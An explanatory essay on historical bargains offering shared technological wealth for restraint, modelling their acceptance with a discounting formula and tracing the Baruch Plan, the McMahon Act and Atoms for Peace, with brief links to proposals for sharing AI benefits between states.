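# Historical promises to share future technological wealth in exchange for restraint

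## What has to be true for a promise of future wealth to buy restraint today?

Several times since 1945, governments have asked other governments to hold back from a technological contest in return for a share of the wealth they expected the technology to produce. The best-known offers concerned nuclear energy and include the Baruch Plan of 1946, the American programme Atoms for Peace, which began in 1953, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and couples a ban on acquiring weapons with a promise of civilian nuclear help. Another offer concerned metals on the deep ocean floor, which a United Nations convention of 1982 declared the "common heritage of mankind", meaning that no state owns them and everyone should share the proceeds. Some researchers now propose similar deals for artificial intelligence (AI).

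In an agreement of this sort, called a restraint bargain, one party gives up or limits a competitive activity in return for a share of benefits. Benefit sharing means giving others access to a technology, the resources behind it or the money it earns. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the same three categories for AI.

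On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had, once an adequate system of international control was working. All states would leave dangerous nuclear work to a new international body, the Atomic Development Authority, which would also promote the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

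To describe any such bargain, one has to know who holds back, what they give up, what they get in return, when they get it, who controls delivery, and what happens if someone cheats. Baruch's speech, printed in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), has a long passage on punishment but gives no date for the benefits. Baruch did see that a promise alone would not be enough, at least for his own side. Before a country gives up a winning weapon, he said, "it must have more than words to reassure it".

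### The acceptance condition

A state weighing an offer of this kind compares what it would get by holding back with what it would get by competing. In its simplest form, the state accepts if

q × d^T × s × V + R ≥ C

Here V is the future wealth, s the share on offer and T the delay in years. The yearly discount factor, d, measures how much less a benefit counts for each year of waiting, and q is the chance that the wealth appears and the other side keeps its promise. R is the immediate benefit of restraint, including safety from a rival who also holds back. C is what the state expects to gain by competing.

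Discounting means counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. If d is 0.95, a benefit one year away counts for 95 per cent of the same benefit today, and one twenty years away for about 36 per cent. Governments routinely discount when they appraise roads or power stations. The British Treasury uses a rate of 3.5 per cent a year, equal to a d of about 0.966. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommended 3 per cent, and in September the American radio station WDEZ reported that the Treasury would make the cut. A d of 0.95 equals a rate of 5.3 per cent a year, which discounts the future more heavily than either of those rates.

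Only part of the 3.5 per cent is impatience. In Freeman and Groom's breakdown, half a percentage point is a preference for sooner over later. Two points reflect the expectation that people will be richer in future, so an extra pound will matter less to them. The last point is an allowance for catastrophic risk, which is a kind of doubt. Doubt belongs in q in the acceptance condition, so including this point in d as well would count it twice.

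Illustrative numbers show how the terms work together. Let V be 100 and s be 0.3, so the promised share is 30. Let d be 0.95, R be 0 and C be 8. If the wealth is twenty years off and the recipient thinks the promise has a 30 per cent chance of being kept, the offer is worth about 3.2, and the recipient refuses. If the wealth is two years off and the chance is 90 per cent, the same share is worth about 24.4, and the recipient accepts.

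| | 30 per cent chance of delivery | 90 per cent chance of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth arrives in 20 years | 3.2 (refuse) | 9.7 (accept) |
| Wealth arrives in 2 years | 8.1 (accept, barely) | 24.4 (accept) |

The better offer is worth about seven and a half times as much as the worse one. Shortening the delay multiplies the value by 2.5 and reducing the doubt multiplies it by 3, so doubt lowers the value somewhat more than delay does. The chance of delivery also determines how long the recipient can wait before the offer stops being worth taking. That limit is more than 23 years with a 90 per cent chance of delivery, but only about two years and four months with a 30 per cent chance. A lower discount rate does not help much. At the British Treasury's rate of 3.5 per cent, the distant, doubtful offer is worth 4.5, still well short of 8.

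Treating delay and doubt as separate is a simplification, because a longer promise has more time to fail. If the giver has a 6 per cent chance of dropping the deal each year, the promise has an 88 per cent chance of surviving two years but only a 29 per cent chance of surviving twenty. Bringing the payment forward therefore shortens the wait and also makes the payment more likely to arrive. Some of what looks like impatience in a government may be distrust.

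*Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) reports a 2008 survey experiment in which Americans read about a reform of Social Security, the public pension system, that would impose costs first and bring benefits later. Some read that the benefits would come after five years, others after forty. Support was lower for the longer wait, but there was little sign that impatience was the reason. Respondents doubted that the policy would work as described and that politicians would stick to it. These doubts match the two halves of q. Respondents were judging their own government, which they can vote out. A state has no such power over a rival, so doubt would probably weigh more heavily when it judges a rival's promise, though the experiment cannot show that.

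### Where the doubt comes from

Some doubts are technical, as in 1946, when nobody knew what nuclear power would cost. A more awkward doubt is about what the giver will want to do once the wealth exists. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, meaning that a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and a reason to break it. The term owes much to *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), which examines why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. One of its explanations is that no authority stands above states to enforce a settlement, so an agreement that both would prefer to war can be out of reach even when neither side is lying or misinformed.

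In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out how much a state can credibly promise. In his model, two states divide one unit of benefits in each period, and one of them is about to become stronger. That state can hand over everything in the current period. In later periods it would never accept less than it could then take by force, so it can credibly promise only the rest.

In an invented example, the whole stream of wealth is worth 10 today, the discount factor is 0.9, and the rising state will be able to secure 7 by fighting next period. The most it can credibly offer is all of this period's wealth, worth 1, plus 0.9 × (10 − 7), for a total of 3.7. If the other state can secure 6 by fighting now, it will fight, even though war destroys some of the wealth and a peaceful split could have left both better off. The rising state might sincerely want to pay 6, but it has no way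 to commit itself to doing so later.

Powell's reasoning about war also applies to a technological contest if one reads "competing" for "fighting". The recipient has the most bargaining power before it holds back. If it keeps its side of the deal for twenty years and the leader pulls far ahead, the leader no longer needs the recipient's restraint when the payment falls due. A high q therefore requires something besides goodwill, such as payment in instalments or delivery through a body the leader does not control.

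### Safety now, and the pull of competing

Wealth does not have to be the only benefit the recipient gets from restraint. In the refused offer above, the promised share was worth 3.2 against a C of 8. The recipient would accept if mutual restraint also brought safety (R) worth 4.8 or more. R can begin on the first day, long before the wealth arrives, but it depends on each side being able to see that the other is really holding back. Safeguards serve this purpose through inspections and accounting meant to show that civilian nuclear material is not going into weapons. A state that cannot check on its rival should put R close to zero, or below zero if the rival may be racing in secret.

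C can also change, and the form of the payment can move it in the wrong direction. Dennis and colleagues point out that a credible promise to share AI's gains would make "losing" a race less harmful, which gives a lagging state less reason to run. They also cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology with the lagging state has the opposite effect, because it narrows the gap, improves that state's chance of winning and can draw it into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. A cash payment seems less likely to do this than a reactor or a powerful computer, although money can buy those too. The problem is worst with dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses.

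A broken promise can also leave the recipient worse off than no promise, although the condition values it at zero. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has built its plans around shared AI and then loses access may end up more dependent and more exposed than before. If it gave up its own programme in the meantime, it has lost that too.

### What the condition leaves out

The arithmetic includes only what the recipient gets, but governments often care about relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival. In the example, the recipient takes 30 and the other side keeps 70. Even if the recipient's finance ministry is delighted with 30, its defence ministry might worry about what the rival will buy with the extra 40. Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) showed that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two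 rivals, but that the effect is much weaker when there are many states. Two superpowers may therefore fail to agree on terms that a hundred smaller states would sign.

Fear of a stronger rival involves more than envy of its share. In Fearon's model of preventive war, the declining state's problem is that the rising state will demand more in every later period, and it will have to give way each time. A state that lets another take the lead in a decisive technology may likewise have to make concessions in disputes about borders or trade. s × V leaves out this loss. It could be counted in C, as the value of not falling behind, but then C becomes very large and very hard to estimate, and almost any refusal can be explained after the fact.

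Leaders do not usually reason like this either. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the early efforts to control nuclear energy and found policymaking closer to "muddling through" than to grand strategy, with domestic politics, short-term aims and poor information all shaping decisions. Fearon deliberately left out irrational leaders and those who take the benefits of a war while others bear its burdens. Discounting the future by a fixed yearly factor is the standard model in economics, but *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice* (Streich and Levy, 2007) describes several ways in which people's actual choices depart from it. The condition is therefore a poor guide to what Baruch or Stalin was thinking. It is more useful for comparing offers, because applying it means identifying whether the prize was too small, the wait too long,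 the promise too doubtful, or competing too attractive.

### Three meanings of failure

People who call one of these bargains a failure may mean quite different things by it.

The state may have refused the offer because it judged that holding back was worth less than competing, or it may never have reached a judgement. The Baruch Plan failed this way. A refusal is little evidence of whether the wealth would have appeared or whether the giver would have shared it, since neither was tested.

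In other cases, a state accepted the offer and held back, but the benefit never came because the technology earned less than its promoters had forecast or the giver kept the proceeds. Such a bargain can seem a success to the giver, which obtained restraint and paid little for it. But other states may then assign a lower q to the next offer.

Finally, the recipient may have taken the reactors or the money and gone on competing as before, perhaps with their help. This failure is the hardest to establish, because it requires judging what the state would have done without the deal. Apparent successes are hard to judge for the same reason. A country that accepted civilian nuclear help and never built a bomb may have kept its word because of the help, or it may never have wanted a bomb.

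## What did the Baruch Plan offer the Soviet Union, and why was it refused?

Most of the plan that Baruch presented in June 1946 came from five consultants to the State Department. That January, Secretary of State James Byrnes had asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the control of atomic energy. The committee appointed the consultants as a board. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that ran dams and power stations, led it, and its members included Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. The board finished its work in about seven weeks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed something much more ambitious than a ban on the bomb.

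### Taking dangerous work away from states

The consultants decided that inspection alone could not enforce a promise not to build bombs. A uranium reactor built for power also makes plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what the operators intended as well as what they were doing. A single uranium enrichment plant would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check on the workers as well as the instruments. Few good scientists would want the job, and without them the inspectors would soon know less than the people they were inspecting. Each state would also have a reason to cheat, because it would fear that the others were cheating.

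The Acheson-Lilienthal Report therefore proposed barring states from the dangerous work. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made bomb material in quantity, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. This would make cheating much easier to spot, because any uranium mine outside the Authority's control would itself be a violation, and inspectors would not have to trace its ore to check that it was used for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, has never had powers like these.

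A government might still seize the international plants on its own territory, and no United Nations guard could stop a great power's army. The consultants proposed spreading plants and stockpiles around the world in a "strategic balance", so that if one country seized the plants within its borders, the others would have similar plants to take over. The consultants estimated that the country would need a year or more after the seizure to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war.

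A working atomic plant on Soviet soil may have been the most valuable part of the plan for the Soviet Union. While all the existing plants were in the United States, Barnard and colleagues admitted, other countries could rely only on American good intentions or on secret programmes of their own. The United States could not easily have taken back a plant on Soviet soil, so the Soviet Union would have depended less on American promises. But it would have received the plant only after opening its territory to surveyors and giving up control of its mines.

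States and private firms could carry on the safer activities, some of them under licence. These included running small research reactors and using radioactive materials in medicine and science. They also included, more doubtfully, power stations running on "denatured" fuel, which is uranium or plutonium with something added to make it unfit for bombs.

### What Baruch changed

According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman chose Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. He kept the Atomic Development Authority but made punishment central to the plan.

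Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto sanctions. Baruch wanted them to give up that right in atomic matters. In the speech that Atomic Archive reprints, he argued that there would be no time for a long debate, because a state that seized an international plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

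Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Truman's Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, all thought the veto mattered less than Baruch supposed. Punishing a great power would probably mean war, and a UN veto could not stop the other signatories from fighting one. Removing the veto would still have had some effect. The Spectator's *Russia and the Bomb* (1948), a review of a book critical of the plan, repeated the author's observation that without a veto smaller countries would be legally obliged to allow bases on their territory for use against the offender. Baruch also left himself little room to compromise by making so much of the issue in public.

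Baruch was also friendlier to private business. Zaidi and Dafoe read him as moving uranium mining and refining from the Atomic Development Authority to private industry, but his speech is less definite. He proposed bringing uranium and thorium under the Authority's "dominion", left the form of control to depend on geology and economics, and asked for as little interference as possible with existing private and state arrangements.

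Baruch insisted on an early survey of raw materials, which Zaidi and Dafoe also list among the main features of his plan, but the idea was not his. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had already made control of raw materials the new body's first job, because nothing else would be secure without it.

### How much wealth was on offer?

Baruch offered nations and their citizens the chance to do research, run research reactors and make radioactive tracers, all under licence. They could also produce power, but only "to some extent". He did not say how much power, at what price or from what date.

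The consultants had given more precise figures. Fuel for the safer power stations had to come from dangerous plants, which would generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from the safer ones. About half of all atomic power would therefore remain an international monopoly. The Atomic Development Authority would choose the countries for its own plants on strategic grounds, and could hand the electricity to the host government at the plant's gate. Licensed power stations might go to the countries that bid most. Countries with plenty of coal, oil or water power would presumably bid less.

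Barnard and colleagues saw no prospect of licensing power stations for several years, because the international plants first had to build up a stock of fuel. They also quoted a panel of leading physicists who expected atomic power to supplement coal and oil rather than compete with them. The panel thought atomic energy would probably be more useful as a research tool than as a source of power.

Even the half left to states depended on denaturing, and Baruch warned in June that the public had overestimated it as a safety measure. Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing technically impossible. That is too strong for uranium, since the low-enriched fuel in most of today's power stations is unfit for bombs, but it is roughly right for plutonium. Had the plan gone ahead, engineers would have had to reclassify plutonium-burning power stations as dangerous, and the states' share would have shrunk. Baruch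 may have had this doubt in mind when he said "to some extent", though he did not explain the phrase.

In the acceptance condition, the prize (V) was uncertain and perhaps modest, the share (s) was unspecified, and the delay (T) was at least several years. The more important benefit was safety from American atomic bombs, which is part of R. How soon the Soviet Union would get it depended on the order in which the two sides had to act.

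### Who had to move first

Acheson's committee outlined a staged transition in the letter accompanying the consultants' report. The table combines that outline with the consultants' account of what each stage would involve.

| Stage | What the United States gives up | What the Soviet Union gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Enough scientific information for others to judge the plan | Little or nothing |
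| International control of raw materials | Control of its uranium and thorium, and most of its remaining scientific secrets | Control of its uranium and thorium, and the secrecy of its deposits |
| International control of production | Industrial know-how and the great plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford | Any such plants of its own |
| International control of explosives | Bomb designs and the Los Alamos laboratory | Any weapons research of its own |

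The committee deliberately set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. Baruch also set no date, and he proposed that the United States disarm only after control was working.

Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium and thorium. The United States held a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases across half the globe. Wallace complained that Washington was asking to see both cards immediately, after which "we will decide whether we want to continue to play the game". Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States could walk away after the early stages having lost little.

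Wallace somewhat understated what the Americans would reveal. Acheson's committee thought that the information released during the negotiations alone might save a well-equipped country up to a year on a five-year bomb programme. But in the early stages, a Soviet government that handed over its mines and kept its word would have had to stop its programme for lack of uranium, while the Americans would still have had their bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* pointed out that the existing plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition, leaving the United States in "a favorable position" if the plan collapsed. The consultants wrote this to reassure Americans, but the State Department published the report, so Soviet officials could read it.

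Uranium also gave the Soviet Union more bargaining power than it seemed to. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, was secretly trying to buy up the world's uranium ore, and in December 1945 he claimed control of 97 per cent of its output. He usually forecast that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had no good uranium, and a survey of Soviet deposits would have shown whether he was right about that.

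The text that Baruch put forward on 5 December 1946, which Gromyko sent to Moscow (Gromyko, 1946, *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*), also gave the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission the power to decide when each stage of the plan was over. The Soviet Union could normally count on two of the commission's twelve votes, including its own.

### The Soviet case

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, had replied to Baruch on 19 June with a proposal that put disarmament before controls. His draft convention would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require states to destroy their bombs within three months of its taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would handle the exchange of scientific information and compliance with the ban, and the veto would remain in place.

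The Americans were never likely to accept, because they would have had to disarm before anyone could check that others were not arming. According to the newspaper report *Soviet's Proposal*, Dutch delegate Eelco van Kleffens objected by listing earlier bans that had failed, and noted that the major powers had kept researching gas and germ weapons after thirty countries signed a protocol against their use in 1925.

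Gromyko thought the Americans were using control as an excuse for delay. In his speech of 14 February, printed in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), he complained that Washington had made the ban wait for a vast inspection system that would take years to work out, while it went on making bombs that some people were using as a "lever" on other countries. He also objected to the veto clause's assumption that the great powers were the most likely to cheat. He conceded that an inspection body could make its everyday decisions by majority vote, so long as the veto applied to sanctions.

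The promised wealth did not tempt him. In March 1947, according to the newspaper report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he argued that international management, taken to its logical conclusion, would mean countries dividing the profits according to their shares. He also said that the Soviet Union could not let a control body interfere in a state's economic life. Both objections concern the terms of benefit sharing, since a country with a small share would get a small return and have little say in where the next power station was built.

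Andrei Vyshinsky, the deputy foreign minister, developed the argument at the General Assembly in the autumn of 1948. He said that international ownership would violate sovereignty, that the controlling body could easily paralyse the development of many countries, and that its inspectors would give American commanders a complete map of military targets inside the Soviet Union. Instead of international ownership, he proposed quotas to divide raw materials and atomic fuel fairly among countries. A draft directive to the Soviet delegation that November added that quotas would be useless without a ban on the weapons themselves.

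Like the Soviet Union, India disliked international ownership, though it supported the majority plan in substance. Its delegate, Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, asked why an international body should own atomic raw materials when private companies could own oil. The Canadian and British delegates replied that all international cooperation requires giving up some sovereignty, and that countries such as Canada and the United States would be contributing the most.

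The British physicist Patrick Blackett raised the economic objection in his book *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy* (1948). According to the Spectator's reviewer, Blackett thought that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had much to gain from atomic power, and that an international body with the powers Baruch wanted might seriously hold back its development. Blackett also doubted that the American offer was generous, because he did not think atomic bombs would be decisive against a country as large as the Soviet Union, and he thought inspection would help an enemy find Soviet arms factories.

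If he was right about power, a larger prize did not necessarily make the bargain more attractive. The Soviet Union could try to develop atomic power for itself, and the more it needed that power, the more it risked by letting others control the supply. In the acceptance condition, a larger V raises the value of the promised share, but it can also raise C, the value of going ahead alone. The Soviet Union connected a small nuclear power station to its grid in 1954 without help from an Atomic Development Authority. It is less clear how badly it needed atomic power in 1946, since it had large reserves of coal and oil.

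The Spectator reviewer was unpersuaded by much of this. He argued that a few hidden weapons could matter a great deal, since the Allies might not have dared to land in Normandy in 1944 if they had known Germany had even two or three bombs. Soviet speeches about destroying the bombs did not suggest that Moscow thought them unimportant either. But he took seriously the Soviet fear of being in a permanent minority on any control body, which he called "the root of the whole matter".

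He also described the Soviet concessions as "too little and too late". In 1947 Moscow offered inspection, but only of plants that governments had declared. In 1948 it agreed that the ban and the control system could be concluded at the same time. By then most of the other delegations wanted inspectors who could search anywhere for secret plants.

### What Stalin's files show

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* helps to show whether these public arguments were real reasons or excuses. In it, the historian David Holloway introduces cables from Stalin's personal files.

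Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. On 12 October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov and Lavrentii Beria to warn that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any kind of verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan at the General Assembly as a device for keeping the American monopoly, and warned that other countries might also acquire atomic bombs.

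On 7 November Molotov cabled Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. He suggested adding permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed two days later. Holloway judges that this attention to detail does not mean they thought an agreement possible, or even desirable. Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political advantage from its monopoly, and offering a reasonable-sounding alternative helped him do that.

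Forty years later, Gromyko was more direct. He said he was certain that Stalin would never have abandoned the Soviet bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. The recollection is late, but Gromyko conducted the negotiations, and his account fits the date of the crash programme.

At the end of December 1946, ten members of the Atomic Energy Commission voted for its report, which included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the Wilson Center account shows that it took place in the Commission, where no country had a veto. The abstentions mattered because the report went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have one.

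### Could better terms have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Stalin was set on having a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Many American officials wanted to keep their own bombs, partly to offset the size of the Soviet army in Europe, and they expected their lead to last. By mid-1946, in Zaidi and Dafoe's account, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

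The plan had a deeper problem that more tactful diplomacy could not have solved. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb the Soviet Union. The first stages of the plan might therefore have made R negative for the Soviet Union, which would have become more exposed before the United States gave up a single weapon.

Other writers put more of the blame on the American terms. Blackett thought the United States meant either to make the Soviet Union look at fault to the world or to gain a military advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a similar view from the historian Shane Maddock, who wrote in *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010) that Baruch designed his plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". They also report that most historians think Baruch and his team preferred no deal to a compromise. On this evidence the offer was not generous, because the Soviet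 Union would have taken most of the early risk in return for benefits with no set date or amount.

But the poor terms probably did more to make the refusal easy to defend than to cause it, since the evidence suggests that Stalin would have rejected better ones too. That evidence is not conclusive. Starting a bomb programme does not prove that a government would never trade it away, and nobody offered Stalin an early halt to American production. Still, Zaidi and Dafoe think that history would have had to be very different for an agreement to be likely. Their examples include a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, rough military equality between the two countries, and leaders far more worried about an arms race.

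### A promise to an ally

That same summer, Britain learned that it could not rely on American promises of atomic cooperation. It had begun a serious bomb project before the United States did, then moved its scientists into the American project as the junior partner. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their work, and Churchill let the American president decide what share of any post-war commercial benefits would be fair for Britain. In September 1944, the two men signed a memorandum at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, saying that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it.

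On 1 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch's speech, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. The act tightly restricted the sharing of atomic information with other countries and made no exception for Britain. Roosevelt was dead, and most members of Congress had never been told of the wartime agreements. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952.

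The act came a year after Stalin's decision and so cannot explain it, but it suggests that q, the chance that a promise of this kind will be kept, is low. Britain was a close ally that had already made its contribution, yet the collaboration promised at Hyde Park lasted less than a year after Japan's surrender. A treaty approved by the Senate would have been harder to set aside than a private memorandum between two leaders, but Baruch could not guarantee one. He told the Commission in June that the American contribution was "subject of course to our constitutional processes".

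## What did Atoms for Peace promise, and what was delivered?

By the end of 1953 the United States no longer had a nuclear monopoly to bargain with. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and Britain had followed in 1952. President Dwight Eisenhower gave the *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953) to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December. He warned that other countries, "possibly all others", would eventually learn how to make nuclear weapons.

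Eisenhower proposed that the governments with nuclear stockpiles jointly contribute uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. Fissile material, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium, can sustain a chain reaction, so it can fuel either a reactor or a bomb. The agency would guard this material and distribute it for use in farming, medicine and, as a "special purpose", generating electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world".

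### Less to give up than in 1946

The Baruch Plan would have taken uranium mines, dangerous plants and eventually bombs out of national hands. Eisenhower's proposal left them all under national control and did not require anyone to disarm first. The early contributions would be small and could begin before countries agreed on worldwide inspection. The Spectator wrote in *News of the Week* (1953) that the whole point of the scheme was to avoid disarmament, weapons bans and inspection.

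Eisenhower hoped that Atoms for Peace would reduce the danger of war. Henry Sokolski, who runs an American non-proliferation centre, traces the idea to fear of a "knockout blow". Sokolski's *Early International Nuclear Controls* quotes a panel of State Department consultants who wrote in January 1953 that the Soviet Union might be able to wreck the American economy beyond recovery with as few as 600 bombs. The panel wanted both sides' stockpiles small enough that neither had to fear such a blow. If each country kept contributing nuclear material to a common store, it would have less for weapons.

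However, equal contributions would have taken a much larger share of the Soviet arsenal than of the American one. David Fischer, an IAEA official for more than twenty years, writes in his *History of the IAEA* that the United States had about 1,200 warheads in 1952 and the Soviet Union 50. If each side had given up enough material for 25 bombs, the United States would have lost 2 per cent of its arsenal and the Soviet Union half. Eisenhower left the ratio of contributions to private talks, but two days after the speech he wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

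The offer was different for countries without nuclear weapons. They had no stockpile to reduce and stood to get technology the United States had kept secret since the war. Davenport (2022) points out in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*, a review of a history of the IAEA, that Eisenhower did not mention safeguards, but American negotiators soon added them to the offer. A recipient would promise to use what it received only for peaceful purposes, and would let inspectors check.

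This was a modest request, because the promise covered only the supplied reactor and its fuel. A country would not break it by building a bomb with other equipment. Most recipients had no weapons programme to give up. For them C, the value of competing, was close to zero, so even a small or doubtful benefit was worth accepting.

### Moscow's objections

Soviet propagandists attacked the speech at once. The newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists quoted one of them, Boris Leontyev, accusing Eisenhower of threatening atomic war. The official reply of 21 December was calmer. Moscow agreed to private talks but wanted the nuclear powers to promise not to use atomic or hydrogen weapons. At the end of January 1954 Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov handed a draft of such a promise to the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, who cabled it home from Berlin.

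A longer Soviet note followed in April. Its text is attached to the CIA's *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal* (1954), a memorandum to the agency's director. The Soviet government argued that states would contribute a small part of their material and put the rest into bombs. Because production was rising every year, it said, the contributions would only make it look as if less material was going into weapons. It also objected that the plan did not limit the use of weapons that states already had.

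Its strongest objection, which Acheson's consultants had raised in 1946, was that power reactors also make plutonium. Some designs produce more fissile material than they consume. Spreading reactors around the world could therefore increase the amount of bomb material, even if every gram in the common store went to peaceful uses.

Dulles seems not to have known this. Fischer reports that when Molotov raised the problem with Dulles, an American diplomat, Gerard Smith, had to explain to Dulles that Molotov was better informed. The Soviets later asked how the Americans proposed to stop the material from spreading. Smith recalled that the Americans' best answer was that "ways could be found".

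### Why the Soviet Union joined anyway

On 1 May 1954 the United States told Moscow that it would set up the agency with or without Soviet help. That August, according to the newspaper report *Report On Talks With Soviet*, Dulles called the latest Soviet note 99 per cent negative. The Americans then drafted a statute with seven other countries, all allies or uranium producers. On 18 July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks and offered 50 kilograms of uranium-235.

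The Soviet Union had not withdrawn its objections, but if it stayed out of the proposed agency, the United States would write the rules and take the credit. Soviet officials also wanted influence among developing countries, and Soviet physicists wanted contact with foreign colleagues, whom they had hardly met since the war. The CIA had already noticed signs that Moscow feared a propaganda defeat. In *Report for Atomic Energy Commission*, an American participant in early technical talks gave a similar impression, that the Soviet experts disliked the idea of an agency but felt they had to be involved in case it came into being.

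Membership in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also carried few obligations. Members had to pay their share of the running costs, but they had to accept inspection only if they took the agency's help. The Soviet Union obtained a rule that questions of international security would go to the Security Council, where it had a veto. India, which joined the talks in 1956, opposed extensive safeguards and secured wording that limited them to those relevant to a particular project. Eighty-two states attended the conference that approved the statute in October 1956, and the agency came into existence on 29 July 1957. Because membership required so little, the Soviet Union's decision to join is weak evidence that it had accepted a bargain over weapons material.

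### The store that stayed empty

The pledges were uneven. The United States promised 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and said it would match whatever other countries gave before July 1960. Britain promised 20 kilograms.

| | Uranium-235 pledged | Warheads in 1952 | Warheads in 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,000 kg | 1,200 | 18,700 |
| Soviet Union | 50 kg | 50 | 1,700 |

The IAEA later adopted 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. By that measure, the American pledge contained enough uranium-235 for about 200 bombs and the Soviet pledge enough for two. But the Soviet uranium was low-enriched, as most of the American uranium was expected to be, so neither country was offering much that could be used in a weapon without further enrichment.

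Only tiny quantities of the fissile material reached the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. The statute allowed for storehouses and guards, but the agency never needed them. Fischer's *Looking back*, an article for the IAEA's thirtieth anniversary, gives part of the explanation. Eisenhower had assumed that fissile material would be scarce and that customers would queue for it. By 1957 there was a glut, and competitive nuclear power was much further off than he had imagined.

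American politics also kept the IAEA's uranium store empty. Many members of Congress did not want an international body passing American uranium to countries friendly to the Soviet Union. By supplying countries directly, Washington could choose the recipients and send its own inspectors. Buyers also found direct deals simpler and no more expensive. When Mexico and Yugoslavia later bought American power reactors through the IAEA, the equipment came straight from the manufacturer, and the agency's role was a formality that let them avoid appearing to buy from a superpower.

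The IAEA's first director general, Sterling Cole, complained that these direct deals undercut one of his agency's main functions, even though he was a former American congressman. The United States ignored him and in 1958 went further, accepting the safeguards of Euratom, the atomic energy community of six western European countries, in place of the IAEA's. That shut the agency out of the region outside the United States where nuclear power seemed most likely to grow.

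### What countries received directly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the direct deals possible by loosening the secrecy rules of the McMahon Act. Turkey signed the first agreement under it in May 1955, and by the end of 1959 the United States had agreements with 42 countries. The Soviet Union had reached 26 agreements by 1968. It did not require inspections, but recipients had to promise peaceful use and send back their spent fuel, so they could not keep the plutonium in it.

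An agreement only permitted cooperation. The equipment supplied afterwards was usually a research reactor, a small reactor that trains scientists, runs experiments and makes radioactive isotopes but generates no electricity. American-designed research reactors started up in the Belgian Congo in 1959, Israel in 1960 and Iran in 1967. Soviet ones started up in Egypt in 1961 and in North Korea and Iraq later in the decade. Some of the fuel was suitable for weapons, including the uranium enriched to 90 per cent that the United States supplied for South Africa's SAFARI reactor.

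Knowledge spread faster than anything else Atoms for Peace offered. In August 1955 the United Nations held a conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, where 38 governments submitted 1,067 papers, by the IAEA's count. The nuclear countries competed to publish their secrets, and France described how to extract plutonium from spent fuel. Published methods were the most reliable benefit on offer because a government cannot take them back, but bomb-makers could use them too.

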